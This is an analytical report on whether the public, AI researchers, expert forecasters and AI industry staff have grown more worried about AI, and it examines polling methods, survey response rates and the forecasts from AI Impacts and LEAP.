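People expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Pew's February 2026 survey, the share expecting a negative effect exceeded the share expecting a positive one by 24 points for society and by 8 points for the respondent personally. Anthis and colleagues found the same pattern using a different method and an opt-in sample. In April and May 2023, 59 per cent agreed that robots and AIs may be harmful to them personally, 70 per cent that they may harm people in the United States, and 75 per cent that they may harm future generations.

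The cautious phrase "may be harmful" is easy to agree with, which probably raises all three figures. But the wording was the same in late 2021, when the shares were 51, 65 and 69 per cent. The increases therefore support Pew's finding that worry grew between 2021 and 2023, and show that the growth was not limited to Pew's question or panel.

Quinnipiac's negative share is the highest in the table at the start of this section. It should be among the lowest, because Quinnipiac asks about the respondent's own life. The lack of a middle answer seems to have a stronger effect here than whether the question is about the respondent or society.

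### Naming a danger without a prompt

Far more people will choose a danger from a list than will think of it themselves. Pew tested this with a political question after the 2008 presidential election, asking voters which issue had mattered most to them. Among those given a list that included the economy, 58 per cent chose it, compared with only 35 per cent of those who answered in their own words.

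Answers about job losses from AI also vary with the question. In June 2025, 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks as high in a Pew survey. When Pew asked for their main reason, 9 per cent of that group, or about 5 per cent of all adults, mentioned jobs. When pollsters ask about jobs directly, large majorities expect fewer of them. The comparison is loose, because a person can expect job losses but worry mainly about something else.

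Questions about human extinction produce the widest range of results. The table compares American opt-in samples surveyed in the spring and early summer of 2023. The YouGov figures come from a poll that Elsey and Moss set out to repeat with different wording.

| Question | Answer counted | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss: single most likely cause of human extinction, from a list | AI | 4 |
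| Elsey and Moss: extinction caused by AI within 10 years | At least moderately likely | 9 |
| Elsey and Moss: extinction caused by AI within 50 years | At least moderately likely | 22 |
| YouGov: extinction caused by AI, no time limit | Very or somewhat likely | 44 |
| YouGov: concern that AI might end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46 |
| Anthis and colleagues: "AI is likely to cause human extinction" | Agree | 48 |

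These answers contradict each other less than they seem to. In Elsey and Moss's survey, 42 per cent of respondents chose nuclear war as the most likely cause, but many of them may also have thought AI dangerous. A question with a time limit leaves out people who fear an AI catastrophe only in the distant future. Still, a campaigner could truthfully report that nearly half of Americans think AI is likely to cause extinction, and a sceptic that one in twenty-five considers it the main threat.

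The 4 per cent figure does not show how many people think of AI unprompted, because AI was on the list. Rethink Priorities came closer to measuring that in Britain. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, it asked 1,452 adults to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, and 9 per cent mentioned AI. When YouGov gave British respondents a list in 2023 and let them choose up to three causes, 17 per cent chose AI.

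AI scored higher on YouGov's list than when people named causes in their own words. The usual explanation is that a list reminds people of things they would otherwise forget. But climate change went the other way, with 58 per cent naming it in their own words and 38 per cent choosing it from the list. Rethink Priorities points out that most of its respondents filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two causes each. That would lower every figure in YouGov's poll, yet AI still scored higher there. Perhaps people seldom think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

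Elsey and Moss's poll offers slight evidence of such embarrassment. They asked respondents to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13 per cent, while 9 per cent of respondents held that view themselves. People may have hidden their own fears, but they may equally have overestimated other people's.

### How large does a change have to be?

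When a pollster repeats a question in the same words, a change in the answers can't be due to wording but may be due to chance. Kennedy and colleagues report that Pew's June 2025 survey had 5,023 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within 1.6 points of the one Pew would get from the whole population. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.4 points, and weighting accounts for the rest.

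The margin for a change between two surveys is larger, because both of them contain chance error. It is smaller than the sum of the two margins, since the errors sometimes cancel out. For two independent surveys, the rule is to square each margin, add the squares and take the square root:

√(1.6² + 1.6²) = √5.12 ≈ 2.3 percentage points

In Pew's surveys, the share of people who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025. If the 2021 survey had a similar margin of error, that 13-point rise is more than five times what chance would normally produce. The fall from 51 per cent in 2024 to 50 per cent in 2025 is well within the margin. The rise to 52 per cent in 2026 is also within the margin, which is about 2.4 points for that change because the 2026 sample was smaller, so Pew's data don't show whether concern changed between 2024 and 2026.

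Opinion may still have changed. A rise in concern of one point a year would be too small to detect between one yearly survey and the next. Pew questions many of the same panel members each time, so the true margin of error for a change is probably a little smaller than the formula gives. The margin covers only random sampling error, not errors caused by wording or by people who refuse to take part.

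### Who answers and who pays

Few studies of attitudes to AI use probability samples. Dreksler and colleagues found that 18 per cent of 112 studies in the AI SHARE database used them, while 43 per cent recruited people online without quotas or adjustments. Roser excluded opt-in polls from his comparison of American surveys. As a warning, he cites one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas 3 per cent agreed when Pew put the same question to its probability panel.

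Even a randomly selected sample is imperfect. Of the 5,737 panel members Pew invited in June 2025, 88 per cent took part, but the response rate was 3 per cent when counting everyone who refused to join the panel or later left it. That is lower than in surveys of AI researchers, though Pew can weight its results to match the adult population on education, party, past presidential vote and other characteristics.

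The sponsor of a poll can influence the result through the wording, the order of the questions and the choice of what to publish. Order alone can change a result by ten percentage points. In December 2008, 88 per cent of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when it had just asked them about President George W. Bush, compared with 78 per cent when it had not. A campaign group could expect gloomier answers about AI in general if it asked about AI catastrophes first.

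Polls from April 2023 about pausing AI research suggest that framing has a real but modest effect. YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support, depending on the version of the question. One version mentioned that more than a thousand technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" leaders had signed and that others disagreed, and it found 51 per cent support and 25 per cent opposition. Even with this more neutral wording, supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one. The counterargument alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the polls, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still got 60 per cent support.

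These results are a reason to read the questionnaire before dismissing a campaign group's poll. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns for limits on advanced AI and has an interest in showing that the public agrees. Its poll results deserve more trust when a pollster with no stake gets a similar answer with a balanced question.

### Worry and political priority

People can be worried about AI and still want politicians to deal with something else first. When people say how worried they are about AI, they judge it on its own, but when they rank problems, they have to compare it with prices, health care and war. Suppose a voter rates her concern about AI at eight out of ten and her concern about rent at nine. A poll about AI would count her as very worried, but a poll on the country's most important problem would record only her concern about rent.

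Agree-disagree questions can blur the difference between rating an issue as important and ranking it above others. Anthis and colleagues found that 72 per cent of Americans considered AI safety one of the most important issues in the world, but respondents were free to think the same of many other issues.

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy organisation, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fifty-nine per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more. Many of them mentioned climate change. Disagreement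 with the statement is therefore poor evidence that a person thinks AI is safe.

People who say in a survey that they are concerned about AI do not necessarily think about it much. Elsey and Moss suggest that respondents may use "concerned" to mean that a danger is likely, that it would be terrible, that they feel anxious about it, or some mixture. When they asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, 72 per cent answered only a little or not at all. Similarly, 65 per cent of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, but that does not show how many would change their vote over the issue.

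### What holds across different wordings

Roser compared five surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all of them. The same was true of Pew's two questions from February 2026, which he did not include. So the finding does not depend on the middle answer, on "not sure" or on whether the question is about oneself or society. It also holds within both main parties. In June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and about one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned.

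However, his title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, is slightly too strong. When Navigator Research, which tests political messages, asked people whether their view of AI was favourable or unfavourable, 49 per cent said favourable, and its separate figures for men and women imply that fewer said unfavourable. This question measures whether people like AI rather than what they expect it to do. An office worker who enjoys using a chatbot can view AI favourably and still expect it to do more harm than good.

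Roser also reads too much into Quinnipiac's survey when he concludes that the 73 per cent of respondents who were concerned about a threat to human survival all believe there is such a risk. The answers do not establish this, because "concerned" can have several meanings, as Elsey and Moss describe.

Whether a survey finds that most Americans are negative about AI depends on the question. The share is above half in Pew's June survey and Quinnipiac's poll but about 40 per cent in Gallup's and Annenberg's. Results on strong feelings are more consistent, with both Ipsos and Annenberg finding far more people at the negative end of the scale than the positive. The increase in worry between 2021 and 2023 is fairly well supported, because it appears in two series with different questions and different kinds of sample. The trend from 2023 to 2025 is less certain because it depends on which question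 a pollster repeated.

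## Have AI researchers and other experts become more worried?

AI researchers did not share the jump in worry that Pew recorded among Americans between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and again in October 2023, after public opinion had shifted. Between the two surveys, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner, but the average probability they gave to disaster fell. The surveys experts answered in 2025 mostly asked new questions, so it is harder to tell whether they grew more worried that year.

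### Researchers' answers from 2016 to 2023

The longest series comes from a question in which researchers divide 100 per cent among five possible outcomes of very powerful AI, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table shows the answers to this question and to two others that Grace and colleagues repeated. A dash means they give no figure for that year.

| Measure | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
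|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share of researchers who gave it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

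The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size, stayed at 5 per cent throughout. But it can hide large shifts in opinion and exaggerate small ones, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2022, 48 per cent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 per cent. If another three in a hundred had done so, the median would probably have been 10 per cent, and newspapers could have reported that researchers' fears had doubled since 2016. A year later the share had fallen to 38 per cent, but the median was still 5 per cent.

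The mean and the share giving at least 10 per cent are more sensitive to small shifts, and both fell. The share fell by ten percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The question had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, and if opinion had stayed the same, two simple random samples of those sizes would differ by more than about 4.5 points only one time in twenty.

A more serious possibility is that the fall reflects a change in who answered. AI Impacts drew on a wider pool of authors in 2023, but those from the original two conferences gave much the same answers that year as the full sample, so the wider pool does not account for the fall. Unfinished questionnaires might, because 179 of the 738 people who took part in 2022 gave no usable answer to this question, whereas nearly everyone answered it in 2023. If all 179 would have given less than 10 per cent, the 2022 share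 would have been 36 per cent instead of 48, and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, since people who abandon a long questionnaire are probably busy or bored rather than all of one opinion, but the missing answers still make the fall likely rather than certain.

The average probability researchers gave to extremely good outcomes fell slightly between 2022 and 2023, as did the probability they gave to extremely bad ones. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the average answers for 2023: 23 per cent for extremely good, 29 for on balance good, 21 for more or less neutral, 18 for on balance bad and 9 for extremely bad. Among researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

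The expected date of very powerful AI changed much more than the expected danger. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved thirteen years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The question about outcomes cannot measure any worry this caused, because respondents must assume that such machines will arrive. For example, a 40-year-old researcher might have expected them after her death when asked in 2022, but before her retirement when asked in 2023. She could answer 5 per cent both times and still be far more anxious the second time. In 2023, AI Impacts added a question about extinction within the next hundred years, which could in principle detect such a change, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

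Support for safety research is the only measure in the table that clearly rose. It increased by nineteen points between 2016 and 2022. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about nine points. The further rise of two points in 2023 is too small to mean anything. Over the same years, researchers also came to take more seriously the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable machine may follow people's instructions exactly and still not do what they meant. In 2023, 54 per cent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

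Researchers had therefore become more cautious by the summer of 2022, before the jump in public worry. Greater caution does not necessarily mean greater fear, since someone may want more safety research simply because AI now has more users. Estimates of the chance of disaster also did not rise steadily over those years. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by another team, in which 524 authors from the same two conferences gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2 per cent.

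AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Katja Grace still described the results as "coming soon" in an FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. The organisation has a web page about the round, but no paper with figures to compare with those for 2022 and 2023 seems to have appeared. Such a paper would extend the series to 2024, but not to 2025.

### Vague outcomes and an interested organisation

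Critics of these surveys say the bad outcomes are defined too vaguely. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" could cover a permanent world dictatorship or the collapse of civilisation, and the separate questions about extinction also include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace accepts much of this in AI Impacts' FAQ, saying it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She says the share may be low, since some researchers wrote in other dangers and many seem more concerned about those. Headlines saying that researchers put the chance of human extinction at 5 per cent therefore go beyond what the researchers answered.

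Two of the three versions of the extinction question also produced inconsistent medians: 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in general, and 10 per cent for the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted himself, but the result suggests that a vivid description of the danger can raise the estimate. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of sensitivity to wording counts against the accuracy of the forecasts. It matters less for comparisons over time, because the wording of each version stayed the same.

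Another complaint is about who runs the survey. AI Impacts belongs to a community that worries about existential risk, and this project was funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on the subject. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that such funding was easy to find, so there was little reason to please the funders. Much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each so that people without strong feelings about AI would also take part.

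Her reply addresses the suspicion that someone skewed the results for money better than it addresses a milder one, that people preoccupied with catastrophe will choose to ask about it. The questionnaire does include everyday dangers, and half of the respondents in 2023 rated scenarios such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. Even slanted questions can show a trend if the slant stays the same between rounds.

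Some researchers might also have recognised the organisers and guessed what the survey was about. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Between 8 and 9 per cent responded whichever logos they saw, and reminders later raised the response rate to about 17 per cent. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. A better argument against this concern is that the median was already 5 per cent in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

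### What the missing 85 per cent could change

The low response rate is a harder problem. When Grace presented the 2023 results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks and may not have opened the survey for that reason. The respondents would then be more worried than AI researchers as a whole.

A worst-case calculation shows how much room this leaves. About 15 per cent of the invited researchers took part in 2023, and 38 per cent of those who answered the question gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. They make up about 6 per cent of everyone invited:

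0.15 × 0.38 ≈ 0.06

If none of the other 85 per cent shared their view, the true figure for all invited researchers would be 6 per cent. If every one of them shared it, the figure would be 91 per cent:

0.06 + 0.85 = 0.91

For 2022, with a response rate of 17 per cent and a share of 48 per cent, the same calculation gives a range from 8 to 91 per cent. The two ranges are almost identical, so the answers alone cannot prove whether worry among all invited researchers rose, fell or stayed the same. Any firmer conclusion requires evidence about how much the people who answered resemble those who did not.

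Grace points out in AI Impacts' FAQ that a 15 per cent response rate is normal for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26 per cent, and suggests a rate of about 10 per cent when more than 20,000 people are invited. This shows that AI Impacts did its work competently, but not that its respondents were typical, because other surveys with low response rates may also be biased.

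Her evidence about people's reasons for taking part is more useful. The vague invitation gave people little reason to stay away. About 15 per cent of those who opened the questionnaire left without answering anything. They could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction, so few can have left because that subject annoyed them. In 2023, 95 per cent of those who began answering reached the end.

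An excess of respondents with a special interest in the dangers of AI can't explain the 5 per cent median either. Only about one respondent in ten had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Grace found that the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little, and they are unlikely to have joined the survey to warn about AI.

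A survey can give very different results when its subject attracts the respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how the audience at a Harvard event on the dangers of AI answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers in 2023. The answer options differed and more than two years had passed, but a good part of the gap is probably due to the audience having chosen to attend an event on this topic.

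Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66 per cent as common. Researchers with at least a thousand citations were less likely than average to respond, as were people in Asia. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of each group. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so the lower response from Asia probably reduced the result slightly. These known imbalances could not have created the worry that the survey found, because they were either too small or would have reduced it.

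Citation counts do not settle the reader's objection, however, because we can't tell from them whether someone ignored the e-mail out of contempt for the topic. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only twelve replied, and two of them mentioned, among other reasons, disapproval of what such research might lead to. For the true 2023 share to be 28 per cent instead of 38, about 26 per cent of non-respondents would have to hold the view. A difference of that size between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible, but a true share near 6 or 91 per cent is implausible, because almost all non-respondents would have to agree on a question that sharply divided those who answered.

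The trend is probably more reliable than the level of worry in either year. If sceptics were equally reluctant to take part in 2022 and 2023, their absence would raise both results by a similar amount, and the direction of change would still be correct. But the publicity about AI in 2023 could have changed who was willing to answer, and nobody has measured whether it did.

### A panel that began in 2025

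The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute asks the same people new questions about once a month and plans to continue until 2028. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute picked the experts for their standing, so they are not a random sample of any profession. But when it repeats a question, it can track how particular people's answers change, which is a big advantage over the AI Impacts surveys.

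It has done this with a question about the size of AI's impact on society by 2040. Panel members use a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies, on which credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, farming at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each person spreads 100 per cent over the levels, and the institute works out the average. Someone who gives 30 per cent to level 7, 50 per cent to level 8 and 20 per cent to level 9 has an expected level of 7.9:

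0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.9

Panel members first answered in the summer of 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Fifteen per cent of participants went up by more than one level, and 11 per cent went down by more than one.

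This is the best evidence that experts changed their minds about AI between 2025 and 2026, but it measures how large they expect the effects to be, not whether they expect them to be bad. A cure for cancer and a devastating war could both score highly. The panel's other answers suggest that many experts expect large benefits. In the same spring round, 57.5 per cent thought that AI would have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The panel had not answered that question in 2025, so we can't tell whether their optimism changed too.

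Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the institute asked the panel in detail about AI's possible benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 85 years if it progresses slowly. The median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 500,000 with rapid progress and 1.65 million with slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expected hardly any change in people's life satisfaction. An expert who raised her forecast of AI's impact in 2026 could have been thinking of these gains or of the dangers the panel had considered a month earlier.

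### How likely the panel thinks a disaster is

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI will cause a major harm event by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 per cent and the median superforecaster at 70 per cent, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). An event counts as major if it kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. A single airliner crash can kill 50 people, so a person can think such an event likely without fearing for civilisation. Participants most often had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure such as power grids.

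They gave a much lower probability to a global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people at today's population) within five years. Their forecasts depended on how fast AI develops up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe related to AI.

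| Progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about catastrophes of that size from any cause, including wars and pandemics. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15 per cent if AI progresses rapidly, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of the total danger to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 per cent. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters partly because faster progress would give governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting.

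These figures show considerable worry among experts in 2026, but not whether it has increased, because there is no earlier round to compare them with. The 10 per cent applies only if progress is rapid, so it is not the experts' overall estimate. Calculating an overall estimate would require knowing how likely the experts think each speed of progress is.

### The error in an early LEAP report

The institute asked the experts to predict what percentage of panel members would, at the end of 2030, choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of how AI had developed. It used this format because a vote in 2030 can settle who was right, so the institute can then reward accurate forecasts. An early report on the panel wrongly presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, saying that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030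 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress.

The share of votes that a panel member predicts for rapid progress can differ from the probability she gives it. Suppose she is certain that AI will progress at a moderate pace, but expects 23 per cent of her colleagues to exaggerate and call it rapid. She would answer 23 per cent, although she thinks rapid progress has no chance of happening. Another member might consider rapid progress very likely and give the same answer, because he expects most of his colleagues to use a stricter definition of "rapid" than his.

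Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the institute had announced the panel, pointed out the mistake in November 2025. The institute corrected both its report and the announcement. The current version of *Introducing LEAP* states that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panel members will choose the rapid scenario. The correction does not change the panel's forecasts of catastrophe, but it means that multiplying 10 per cent by 0.23 would not give the experts' probability of a catastrophe through rapid progress.

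### The 2022 tournament as a baseline

The closest thing to an earlier measurement is the forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues ran in 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the tournament's median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk generally. The samples were small, and the uncertainty range for the AI experts was about 0.5 to 10 per cent.

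That 3 per cent cannot be compared directly with the 10 per cent from 2026, because the first is for extinction and the second is for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which is far more likely because it includes disasters that leave survivors. The tournament also had questions about catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, but it did not tie them to a scenario of rapid or slow progress. The groups of experts also differ, as LEAP's median comes from a panel that includes economists and policy specialists as well as people who build AI systems.

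Researchers also do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very low probabilities well, Karger cautioned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He reported that the tournament's experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent and its superforecasters at 1 per cent, and he called these very large numbers.

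His team had seen how much the format can matter. It asked some college graduates to give the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed. In AI Impacts' FAQ she argues that someone who means one in a million would enter 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that the researchers who have thought most about the subject give similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. That is a fair defence of the 5 per cent median, but nobody has tested it by giving AI researchers the lightning example. Until someone does, a difference between two surveys with different formats is very weak evidence that experts have changed their minds.

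### Does any question cover 2025?

Published surveys don't show whether experts grew more worried during 2025, because none repeated the same question about danger with similar experts before and after that year. The AI Impacts series stops in 2024. LEAP repeated a question from the summer of 2025, but that question concerns the size of AI's impact. The panel's questions about catastrophe and major harm date from 2026. Pew's survey of American experts and the University College London survey of researchers each took place once, in 2024.

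In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several times and can reconsider after seeing a summary of the group's views. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1 per cent or less, but LEAP's threshold was hundreds of millions of deaths. The Delphi study doesn't show whether experts have become more worried since 2024, because it has no counterpart from that year and repeated its questions only over a few weeks or months, to let opinions settle.

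*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes the most recent sign of growing unease, a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In October 2023, when AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 per cent chose a slower one and 39 per cent a faster one. This may mean that opinion has moved towards caution. But the AI Impacts question did not offer the option of stopping, and a researcher might support a slowdown as a policy without choosing slower progress as the speed that would make her most optimistic. Even if the change is real, it could have happened at any time in the three years between the two surveys.

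## Are people who work in the AI industry more worried than before?

No one seems to have published a survey that repeats the same questions with a representative sample of staff at the leading AI companies. The evidence on whether these people have grown more worried therefore comes from open letters, interviews, resignations and the remarks of company leaders. It shows far more openly expressed worry in 2026 than in earlier years. Very little of this evidence dates from 2025, when the best-known leader in the industry sounded less worried than he had in 2023.

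A few surveys come close to answering this question. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what AI companies should do, and 51 replied. It was a small one-off survey about safety practices rather than fears. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI whistleblowers, has invited staff of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to fill in an anonymous questionnaire about raising concerns. Its respondents are volunteers, and it has promised a report but does not seem to have published one. The University College London survey compared company and university researchers, but only in 2024.

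### Few voices from inside before 2026

In May 2023, several hundred scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes the one-sentence statement in full. The signatories from OpenAI included its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, but TIME noted that nobody from Meta had signed. The statement named extinction as the only danger from AI, though the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that more immediate dangers such as misinformation and cyberattacks mattered too. Some industry leaders were therefore already voicing fear of extinction by 2023, so a leader who voices it in 2026 is not necessarily more worried than before.

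The first substantial account of what ordinary staff thought came in March 2024, in a report that the US State Department had commissioned from the company Gladstone AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what some of them said in private. One thought their company was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the human-level AI system it expected to build soon. Others worried that hackers could steal the most advanced systems.

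Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, called the level of concern among some of these people "difficult to overstate". But Gladstone chose which remarks to publish and withheld the names of the speakers and their companies, so nobody else can judge how typical the remarks were. At a company with 1,000 employees, an interviewer could collect ten alarming interviews whether 10 or 900 employees were worried.

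In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter demanding a "right to warn". The Verge reported that they feared deeper inequality, manipulation, misinformation and possibly human extinction. Most of their demands concerned secrecy. They wanted companies to stop forbidding staff to criticise them, set up an anonymous way to report problems, and not punish people who spoke out. A month earlier, OpenAI had drawn criticism for making departing employees give up shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to disparage it, a policy it has since dropped, according to The Information.

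The largest statement of 2025 came mostly from outside the industry. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from left and right. They feared that companies would build something nobody could control. Anyone could sign, so the total shows how widely that fear had spread but not how many AI company employees shared it.

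Altman's public remarks meanwhile became more cheerful. In 2023 he urged American senators to introduce licences and outside audits for advanced AI. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). He may have changed his mind about regulation rather than about the danger, but his remarks are not evidence that the industry's leaders grew more worried in 2025.

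### The warnings of 2026

In one week of February 2026, a researcher left Anthropic to write poetry about humanity's situation, and another left OpenAI over ethical concerns. Hieu Pham, who still worked at OpenAI, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* links these warnings to new AI systems that had helped build themselves. It also reports, without giving figures, that most people at the companies remained confident that they could steer the technology without damage to society, and two resignations and a post are too few to contradict this.

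Many more people spoke out in July. More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

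akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on the day the statement came out, 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By early August the count was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. On 29 July, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that pacing it was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That was closer to his tone of 2023 than to his tone of 2025.

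In comments, a few signatories described a change in their own views. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do and still found that "the recent pace of progress has been a shock". Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with ten years in the field, wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she revised her predictions. These comments are better evidence of growing worry than the number of signatures, because the writers compare their present views with their earlier ones. But fewer than a tenth of the signatories left a comment, and people who are surprised by the speed of progress aren't necessarily worried about it.

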